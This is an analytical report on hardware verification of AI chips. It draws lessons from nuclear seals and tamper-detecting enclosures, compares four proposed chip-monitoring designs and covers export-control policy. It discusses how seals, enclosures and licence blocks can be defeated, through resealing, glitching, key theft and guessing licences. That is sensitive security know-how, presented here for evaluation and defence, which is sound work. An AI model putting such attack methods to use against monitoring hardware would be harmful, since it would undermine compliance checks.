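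The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has little choice but to rely mainly on evidence of violations, because the sites it monitors belong to sovereign states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the agency works with their consent and cannot shut down a plant remotely. Its standard agreement with states aims to detect any diversion of nuclear material in time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. A state can cut a seal at any time, but it should not be able to do so secretly. The agency aims to detect diversion within one month for separated plutonium and one year for low-enriched uranium, based on how quickly a state could use each material in a weapon.

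Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report on monitoring AI chips, consider evidence of tampering sufficient for checking what a host has done. A device that must also prevent future misuse has to respond to an attack itself. But evidence alone is weak protection for a signing key, since a host that extracts the key can forge reports until the next inspection. A device that signs reports should therefore also erase its key when it detects an intrusion.

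### Seals and the people who check them

A seal needs a feature that the host cannot copy. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The agency records the random scratches inside the cap before use, and an inspector later returns the seal to headquarters for comparison. In one of the agency's fibre-optic seals, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random as the seal closes. The remaining fibres produce a unique pattern of light, which an inspector can check on site. Electronic seals send light through a loop of fibre and record the time of every opening.

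A unique pattern makes it hard to substitute a copy, but the host may be able to open the original and close it again. Johnston's team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years trying to do this. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported on 94 types of seal, most of them in widespread use, all of which the team had defeated. According to the laboratory, the attacks took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than a second to the time needed to defeat it.

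*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) followed with a more thorough assessment, adding more seals and new results for the earlier ones. The team eventually covered 244 types of seal, 19% of which had some role in nuclear safeguards. The seals' prices varied by a factor of 10,000, so the average time to defeat them is not a good estimate for any particular safeguards seal. The results are also at least about twenty years old, and the IAEA has since introduced new seals.

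Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) defines defeating a seal as opening and resealing it without detection, and describes this as mostly a matter of fooling people. According to DC Velocity's *it's in the way that you use it*, the team concluded that how people use a seal matters more than its type, and that high-tech seals are often very easy to defeat. However good the seal is, an inspector who only glances at it to check that it is closed will miss most such attacks. Inspectors need photographs of the original seal, training in what an attack looks like, and enough time for each seal.

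A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to repair the damage. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which start out with a secret and erase it as soon as someone opens them. To hide the tampering, the attacker would have to restore a secret that no longer exists.

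### Cameras

A camera pointed at the device can show who approached it and when. Petrie and Aarne note that data centres usually have cameras already, but the inspector can't rely on pictures from equipment that the host controls. The inspector's own camera needs a seal, a battery and a key for signing its pictures, which makes it another verification device on the host's premises.

A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes has a 40% chance of catching a four-minute attack that starts at a random time. A host that knows the schedule could start the attack just after a picture. The intervals should therefore be irregular, or movement should trigger the camera.

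The recordings also have to reach the inspector. In June 2021, sabotage at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, Iran, destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there. When Iran later showed inspectors the remains, the camera's storage medium was missing. Sending each picture to the inspector immediately would reduce the risk of losing recordings, but the host would have to permit the connection and let the inspector see whatever else is in view.

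### Meshes that need a battery

Manufacturers have long used a conductive mesh in devices that have to detect an attack themselves. A circuit inside the enclosure monitors the mesh and erases the keys if a track breaks. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes the envelope around an IBM security module. Its tracks zigzag across four layers and are at most 0.3 millimetres apart on the most sensitive layer. The layout differs from one device to the next, and a hard resin makes the envelope difficult to remove.

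The circuit has to monitor the mesh even when the device is off, so it needs a battery from the day it leaves the factory. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost. Heat or vibration during transport can cause a false alarm, so these modules typically travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for its module.

### A key that depends on the cover

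Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery, because the device never stores its main key. The cover contains 16 electrodes that cross 16 others. Tiny manufacturing differences give each cover its own pattern of capacitances (a measure of how much charge two electrodes hold between them). Engineers call such a pattern a physical unclonable function (PUF).

Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, describe how the device can use this fingerprint to protect a key:

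1. At the factory, the device measures 128 differences between capacitances and assigns each to an interval, so that small variations don't matter.
2. It generates a random key, adds redundant data for correcting errors, and combines the result with the 128 values. It stores this combination but not the key.
3. Each time the power comes on, it measures the cover again, corrects a limited number of errors and recovers the key, which decrypts its other secrets.
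4. If the recovered key is wrong, it raises an alarm and erases those secrets.

A hole in the cover changes many of the values, so the device can no longer recover the key. This protects the key even if the host drills while the device is off, much as with an anti-evidence seal. Once the device is running, the key is in its memory, so the device also has to monitor the cover continuously.

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and drilled into several. The electrodes are so close together that a 0.3-millimetre hole always cuts at least one in each direction. The team expected such a hole to change at least 23 of the 128 values, and in one cover it changed 47. A 0.2-millimetre hole also always cuts at least one electrode, but a 0.1-millimetre hole may miss them all.

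Repairs made the damage much harder to distinguish from normal variation. After the researchers reconnected the electrodes around a 0.3-millimetre hole, only eight values were wrong. Temperature changes alone typically caused fewer than five errors, so a device that tolerates slightly more than that might accept the repaired cover. A separate measurement of the total capacitances still revealed the damage. The researchers had switched off a check for broken electrodes that would have detected the unrepaired holes.

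Temperature may be a bigger problem than these tests suggest. In data from the same covers, Garb and colleagues found most values shifted by up to 700 units across the temperature range, and some shifted by 1,500 at 60 °C. The intervals that Immler and colleagues used were only about 500 units wide. Drilling still spread the values far more than heat did, and Garb and colleagues designed an error-correcting code to exploit this difference. They claimed 100 bits of security, meaning an attacker would have to try about 2^100 possibilities.

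Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, showed that the cover is too small for this. They assume that the attacker drills a hole and reads all the undamaged values, leaving only the damaged ones to guess. With 23 damaged values of three bits each, the attacker has to guess 69 bits. A million computers, each trying a billion combinations per second, would need about a week to try every combination of 69 bits, but 40 million years for 100 bits.

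Researchers calculate that a cover needs at least 389 values to provide 100 bits of security, assuming the stored data leak none of the key. Under their assumptions, about 1,400 values would be enough for 128 bits, and they think a finer mesh could provide that many.

Their figure of 389 allows for one failed start in a million. At that rate, 200 devices that each restart daily would together produce about one false alarm every 14 years. The rate is a design target, and nobody has measured one that low in the field.

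An attacker can also try to make a hole too small to detect. Garb and colleagues say lasers can produce holes a few hundredths of a millimetre wide. They recommend a thick casing and resin around the components, because a deeper hole has to be wider and the probe has to fit through it.

### Radio waves inside a server

Wrapping a fine mesh around an entire server is difficult, so Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. Any new object in the case changes the reflections. They tested this by having a robot lower needles through holes in the lid.

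In an empty box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was inserted at least 16 millimetres. A running server was harder to monitor because its fans and changing temperature also affect the signal. The researchers tested the system on one for ten days, using a needle 1 millimetre thick inserted 40 millimetres. Ignoring the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal operation improved the results, but at some moments the system still could not distinguish the needle from ordinary changes.

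The antennas also gave poor coverage of about 30% of the positions that a needle could reach, and the researchers left these positions out of the ten-day test. The underside of the main circuit board was probably vulnerable too. More antennas could help. Suitable radio chips cost less than $5 each, though they are less accurate than the laboratory instrument.

Ten days is too short to show that false alarms are rare. Even if there had been none, the true rate could be as high as one every three or four days, which would be unacceptable for a device that erases its keys at every alarm. For now, the method is better suited to alerting an inspector than to triggering erasure.

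### What FIPS 140-3 level 4 means

Buyers often judge an enclosure by its certificate. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices that hold and use cryptographic keys, has four security levels. At level 4, the enclosure must surround the device completely and be very likely to detect penetration from any direction. If it detects penetration, the device must immediately erase its unprotected keys. The device must also protect itself if the voltage or temperature leaves the normal range, and have safeguards against fault injection.

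A level 4 certificate does not show how hard a device is to attack. Immler and colleagues discuss a Hewlett-Packard module that had certificates at both level 3 and level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. The only apparent difference was that the level 4 module also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range. The module's mesh had tracks and gaps 1 millimetre wide, much coarser than IBM's. An inspector should therefore ask how small a hole the enclosure can detect and request the results of attempted repairs.

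The weak point may also be the software, as with the certified chip in the wallet card. In 2001, two Cambridge researchers extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without opening its case, by exploiting a flaw in the software running on it. The hardware had the highest rating under the original standard. The standard is about protecting keys, so a certified box could still hash the wrong traffic.

In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the manufacturers disclose little about how the protection works, so outsiders cannot judge it well. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, including Immler, also list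 protection against state-level attackers among the open problems for AI hardware.

### Cooling, power and repairs

An enclosure has to let power in and heat out. In the design that Garb and colleagues describe, the power supply is the only component the host can still reach, so the device has to monitor the supply voltage for glitches. It also has to store enough energy to finish erasing its keys if the host cuts the power.

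A small box that hashes traffic could probably shed its heat through a metal plate, but an AI chip can produce 1,200 watts and would need more cooling. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that offers no straight path to the inside, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. Another option is a sealed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop outside the enclosure. Engineers still have to build and test these ideas.

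Repairs are easiest if the inspector can replace the whole device and take the old one away for examination. This becomes expensive when one enclosure contains many chips. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, an enclosure with 72 chips has a 98% chance of at least one failure that year. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spare chips so that nobody has to open the enclosure.

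Some enclosures can be reset after a repair. Staat and colleagues' system can record a new radio pattern, and Garb and colleagues' device can create a new key from the same cover. The host must not be able to trigger a reset alone. Otherwise it could drill a hole and then reset the device, which would accept the damaged cover as normal.

### Handling alarms and broken seals

An agreed limit on the number of alarms may not expose a host that deliberately sets off some by heating or shaking the device. Suppose 200 devices each have one false alarm every five years on average, or 40 a year in total. If the host causes another ten in a year, the total rises to about 50. But chance alone would produce 50 or more in about 7% of years, so a total of 50 would not prove cheating.

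It is better to ensure that the host gains nothing by deliberately setting off an alarm. The agreement could require the monitored equipment to stop until the inspector has replaced the device, or a second device in a separate enclosure could take over. The inspector's side could abuse a mandatory stop by supplying an oversensitive device to disrupt the host's work. The two sides should therefore test the sensors together and agree on a maximum replacement time.

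The inspector also needs to learn of an alarm quickly. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly send a message confirming that all is well, and that inspectors investigate if one doesn't arrive. With an hourly message, the inspector would know about a wiped key within about an hour instead of at the next visit. A host that had already stolen the key could forge these messages, so they cannot replace visits.

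A broken seal is also ambiguous, because a technician can break one by accident. Treating every broken seal as a violation would give an honest host a reason to conceal accidents, but ignoring broken seals would let a dishonest host break them whenever it wants. A workable rule would require the host to report the damage promptly, leave the seal in place and preserve any camera recordings. The inspector would then replace the device, and both sides would examine the old one in a laboratory. Until they had a result, the inspector would treat all the device's reports since the last successful seal check as unconfirmed, because the seal may have been broken for longer than the host says.

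## Applying the tests to proposed verification of AI chips

Proposals for monitoring AI chips rely on the parts already described, such as signing keys, secure boot, sensors, enclosures and seals. Most published proposals fall under four designs. An evaluator can ask the same questions about each: who makes it, whether an inspector can examine it, what an attacker gains from one successful fault or one stolen key, and what trace an attack leaves.

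### Security features already in AI chips

Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built secure boot and protected computation into their AI chips or announced plans to do so. Baker and colleagues propose using these features for workload certificates, which are statements signed by the chip that it produced a certain model from certain code and data. The inspector would compare the certificates with the host's declarations. A host could leave out the certificate for secret work, so secure boot would have to ensure that the chip always runs software that issues one.

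This design gives the most detailed view of what a chip does, because the others all observe at least part of its work from outside. But the host may control the company that designs the chip, and the inspector would have to examine circuits made with the newest technology. Designers also have to trade security against speed on the same piece of silicon. Experts told Baker and colleagues that they would prefer a separate part of the chip reserved for security, but Nvidia's GPUs use a processor that also does other work.

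Corsec, which helped Nvidia obtain the certificate, reports in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 is certified to FIPS 140-3 level 2. At that level, tampering has to leave evidence, but the device doesn't have to detect it or erase its keys. The number of known flaws is also a poor guide to the chip's security. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected computing and root-of-trust technologies. Nvidia had no programme for paying outsiders to report flaws when Baker and colleagues wrote, so a shorter list for its chips would be weak evidence that they are more secure.

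If a fault at start-up makes the chip accept the host's system software, the chip may sign false certificates until someone restarts it. A host with the chip's stolen key can forge its certificates on any computer. Neither attack necessarily leaves a trace on the chip. If the flaw is in the permanent circuits, only replacing the chip fixes it completely. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

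### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which adds a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and protects it with a secure enclosure. The processor checks whether the chip's work follows agreed rules, so the host can prove compliance without revealing its models. The parties can update the rules only if enough of them approve.

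In the strongest version, the guarantee processor replaces the network controller, so all data the AI chip exchanges with other chips passes through it. The inspector then doesn't have to trust the AI chip's own records of its work. Large training runs normally require thousands of chips to exchange data, so the network connection is a good place to observe them.

The chip's designer could build the guarantee processor into new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the change would be complete between autumn 2030 and late 2034, whereas their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027.

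Another company could fit the processor to existing chips sooner. But an attacker might be able to disconnect it more easily, and someone could divert chips before they reach the company that adds it. The inspector would therefore rely less on the chip's designer and more on the people who assemble and transport the equipment.

An open design makes the guarantee processor easier to examine than the AI chip. An earlier version of the proposal recommended basing it on an open root of trust such as OpenTitan, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A processor that only measures power could be made with old chip technology that laboratories can image easily. One that handles all of an AI chip's network traffic may have to be faster, which would make it harder to inspect.

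Samar Ansari, who wrote that paper, points out that one enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences but creates a single point of failure. If a glitch skips the guarantee processor's final check, a forbidden job may run. A stolen key would let the host forge the device's reports, and perhaps let an unmonitored chip pose as a member of the cluster. Drilling into the enclosure should leave evidence or erase the key, but a glitch delivered through the power supply might do neither.

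Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might tolerate extra costs of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political support. For a billion-dollar data centre, that is $10–20 million, $50 million and $200 million. Nobody has yet shown what an enclosure that resists tampering by a state would cost at this scale.

### Thousands of small licence blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the protection over the whole chip instead. Thousands of small circuits each control a simple but essential function, such as passing data in the right direction. Each works as follows:

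1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to a licensing authority.
3. The authority signs the number with its private key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

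A chip therefore stops by itself if nobody renews its licences. This matters for smuggled chips, because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room. For verification, the licences also give the authority an upper limit on the number of operations each chip can perform.

The arithmetic is correct. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

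Redundancy is meant to force an attacker to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. If glitching one block takes 41 minutes on average, as in the attack on AMD's Zen 3 processor, defeating half of 10,000 blocks one after another would take 142 days. A licence may last only a day. Editing the blocks with an ion beam would require thousands of precise cuts. Petrie also places the security transistors next to useful ones, so that a careless cut breaks the chip.

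This calculation assumes the attacker has to defeat each block separately. A drop in the supply voltage can affect many blocks at once, and identical blocks that check a licence at the same moment might fail together. Petrie therefore suggests randomising the timing of the checks. A single fault could also have a lasting effect if it flips a high bit in the allowance counter, so each block should store its allowance more than once.

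Redundancy also doesn't help against a design flaw or a Trojan in the block, because every copy contains it. Suppose a factory has rigged every random number generator, as Becker and colleagues did with theirs, so that it can produce only 2^32 different numbers. A host with 10,000 chips that receives two licences per block per day would collect 200 million licences a day. After 100 days it would have a licence for about 99% of the possible numbers and could reuse them, provided that each licence is tied only to the number. With sound generators, a new number would have only about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching any of 36 trillion old licences.

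Petrie proposes combining random numbers from several sources and putting different types of block on the same chip. One type uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence must contain 50 of these bits, which the block selects at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper knows at most half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the unknown bits in a licence would then take about a year.

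That estimate is too high if the attacker can request a new selection after each wrong guess. The attacker then has a 1/2 chance of knowing each requested bit and guesses half of the others correctly, so an attempt succeeds with probability (3/4)^50, or about 1 in 1.8 million. With a one-second delay for the selection and another for checking the licence, success takes 41 days on average. The attacker would still have to repeat this for each block.

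### Whether fault protection fits the budget

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that has to resist physical attack. Smartcards and payment terminals use considerable space and power for glitch detectors and for circuits that hide secrets from power measurements. Ansari considers Petrie's budget tight once designers add such protection, but doesn't calculate how much larger the blocks would become.

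The objection is weaker for leaks than for faults. Petrie's main design stores only a public key, so power measurements can't reveal a secret. Every type of block needs protection against faults, but only the variants with secret keys or secret bits also need protection against leaks.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than the space that protection takes up. If protection made each block five times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5% of an H100's transistors, or the designer could keep to 0.5% with 2,000 blocks. If each block's glitch detector gave one false alarm every ten years, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have nearly three a day. Each false alarm would reset a block's allowance and stop part of the chip until a new licence arrived.

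The blocks are also hard to inspect. An inspector has to confirm that every useful data path passes through several of them, which means checking the layout of the whole chip rather than one security block. Petrie recommends auditing the design and taking apart a sample of chips, but one microscope would take years to image a single layer of an H100.

A host that obtained the authority's private key could forge licences for every chip that accepts that key's signatures, whereas extracting a public key would gain it nothing. A forged licence would leave no marks on the chip, unlike ion-beam edits, whose marks a laboratory could find. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

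### Taps, sensors and a jointly secured cluster

The fourth design leaves the AI chips unchanged. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that record a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use and temperature. A small, jointly secured computing cluster analyses the results. The inspector supplies and guards the machines, while the host controls the outer room, the cables and anything people take out.

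The inspector uses the cluster to rerun random parts of the declared work and check whether the results match. The sensors help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. If a data centre uses far more power than its declared jobs require, the host may be running undeclared jobs.

The inspector can buy these devices from companies it trusts, and both sides can examine them. A simple sensor may not need modern technology. The cluster is harder to keep independent of the host's suppliers, because it may need the same type of AI chip as the host to reproduce the host's results. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating such a chip would multiply the cost by about 10,000. Instead, the host could convert some of its code to run on the inspector's chips, and the two sides could check that the results roughly agree.

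A fault in one tap or sensor falsifies only part of the evidence. If the host steals a device's key, it can forge that device's records, but they still have to fit the power measurements and the repeated calculations. Random inspections of the enclosures may reveal a physical attack. A fault in the cluster could do more damage, but the inspector guards those machines.

Measuring from outside is imprecise. If the inspector can account for a data centre's computing only to within 5%, the host of a site with 100,000 chips could conceal the work of 5,000. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as using thousands of chips for several months, so the host could hide a large project within that margin of error. They consider these methods most suitable where a small share of undeclared computing is acceptable.

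Greater precision requires more devices. That site would need 100,000 sensors to have one per chip, or about 1,400 to have one per rack of 72 chips. Taps also can't show what the chips are exchanging if the data are encrypted and the host withholds the key.

### Resisting a state or catching it

Researchers disagree about how secure such devices need to be. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret private project with a budget of $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. His more ambitious goal is to resist a state that attacks its chips openly. Ansari thinks evidence of tampering is a sufficient standard against states. Baker and colleagues look for several independent layers of verification instead of one perfect device.

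Evidence is little use against a host that no longer cares about being caught. For guarantees about future behaviour, Petrie and Aarne therefore want the device to disable the AI chip permanently before an attacker can bypass the rules. Even against other hosts, evidence helps only if inspectors return in time and the other parties are willing to act.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers: features inside the chips, network taps, external sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three independent layers each have a 60% chance of detecting a violation, there is a 94% chance that at least one will detect it. The chance is lower if the layers share a weakness, such as a chip designer who supplies both the counter and the data for interpreting the power meter. The layers also have to cover undeclared data centres, since a host would choose whichever violation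 was hardest to detect.

Whistleblowers are most useful against violations that involve many people. If each person has an independent 1% chance per year of reporting the violation, a project with 100 people has a 63% chance of exposure within a year, while a laboratory with ten people has a chance of under 10%. Whistleblowers could therefore expose a large secret training project more easily than a small team extracting a signing key.

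The US Senate has passed a bill that would apply this method to chip smuggling by paying informants 10–30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House must also approve it. Under a treaty, the informant may live in the state that is breaking the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, rewards, and regular meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for the host state to silence people.

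Tamper evidence combined with independent layers is a more realistic standard for verification than tamper resistance, since nobody has demonstrated an AI chip that can resist tampering by a state for years. An off-switch meant to work after a state leaves the treaty would need that resistance, because the host could then refuse all inspections.

### China's questions about the H20

A host also has reason to fear the device. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, soon after members of the US Congress had proposed making location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star.

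Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports. It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers.

Nvidia's argument is strongest against secret switches. Petrie's licence blocks would be public, but they could still switch off a chip. If one foreign government held the licensing key, it could disable chips that a Chinese company had bought legally. Destroying every copy of the key would also disable the chips permanently.

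Sharing control of the key would help, but if every government has to sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. Requiring only a majority would prevent a government from doing this alone. Baker and colleagues describe another option, in which a few known chips belonging to the host approve its licences while the inspector monitors those chips' communications. The inspector would learn how many licences the host issued but could not withhold any.

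External taps and sensors should be easier for such a host to accept than circuits inside an AI chip, which it can't remove if it becomes suspicious of them. The host can take samples of the external devices apart, restrict what they send, and disconnect any it suspects.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of AI chips. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The same month, the US semiconductor industry's association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's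 Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not comment.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, congressional negotiators obtained the last approval they needed to put it into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

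The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected that the security mechanisms could include on-site audits and legal statements as well as trackers, so they may not require new circuits. It estimated that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software estimates a GPU's location partly from how long signals take to travel (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It runs on the customer's servers and reports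 to a service managed by Nvidia, but it is not a built-in GPS or a remote off-switch, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

Fleet Intelligence may make ordinary smuggling harder. But the customer controls the servers that run it, and researchers have already passed off one computer's GPU report as another's, so the physical inspections are an important addition. Fleet Intelligence checks where a chip is, which is much simpler than proving what the chip has computed. An AI treaty that limited training would need evidence of both.

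### Prototypes and tests

Location checks are the most advanced of these proposals. Researchers have used Nvidia's H100 to demonstrate a version based on signal delays, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for such checks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Fleet Intelligence shows that companies can deploy location software widely, but not that the software can withstand a determined host. In April 2026, Ansari classed three more ambitious designs (on-chip operation counters built for verification, hardware off-switches and FlexHEG) as technically plausible ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but this is only a small part of a FlexHEG. Attacks on OpenTitan and on tamper-detecting covers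 provide evidence about possible components, but they can't show whether a complete device would survive, because the weak point may be a connection between components.

Baker and colleagues recommend building pilots and having leading experts attack them before manufacturing at scale. For the attacks, they suggest an international contest or tests by intelligence agencies. Research on FlexHEG received $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced a further $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Together that is at most $14.1 million, about 1/8,500 of the $120 billion it would cost to replace 4 million flawed chips. Raspberry Pi paid $80,000 in prizes to learn of four attacks on its microcontroller, so a public contest for a guarantee processor would be a cheap way to start.

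### The four designs compared

| | Features already in AI chips | FlexHEG | Small licence blocks | Taps, sensors and joint cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The AI chip's designer and factory | The chip's designer, or another company that adds it later | The AI chip's designer and factory | Suppliers the inspector trusts, with the host checking |
| Can an inspector examine it? | With great difficulty, because the chip is large and modern | More easily, if the processor is separate and its design is open | With great difficulty, because the blocks are spread over the whole chip | Yes for simple sensors, less easily for the cluster's AI chips |
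| What one fault achieves | The chip may run unapproved software and sign false certificates | A forbidden job may pass the check | Usually one block's approval, unless many blocks fail together | One false record, or a false analysis if it hits the cluster |
| What one stolen key achieves | Forged certificates from one chip, or more if chips share a key | Forged reports from one device, and perhaps access to the cluster | Nothing with a block's public key, but the authority's private key unlocks every chip that accepts it | Forged records from one device, which other measurements may contradict |
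| What trace an attack leaves | Often none | A damaged enclosure or erased keys, but perhaps none after a glitch | Marks from circuit edits, but none from a forged licence | Damaged enclosures, or records that disagree |
| State of development | On sale, though researchers have broken similar features in CPUs | No complete working prototype as of April 2026 | No working prototype as of April 2026 | Parts exist, but the complete system needs further research |
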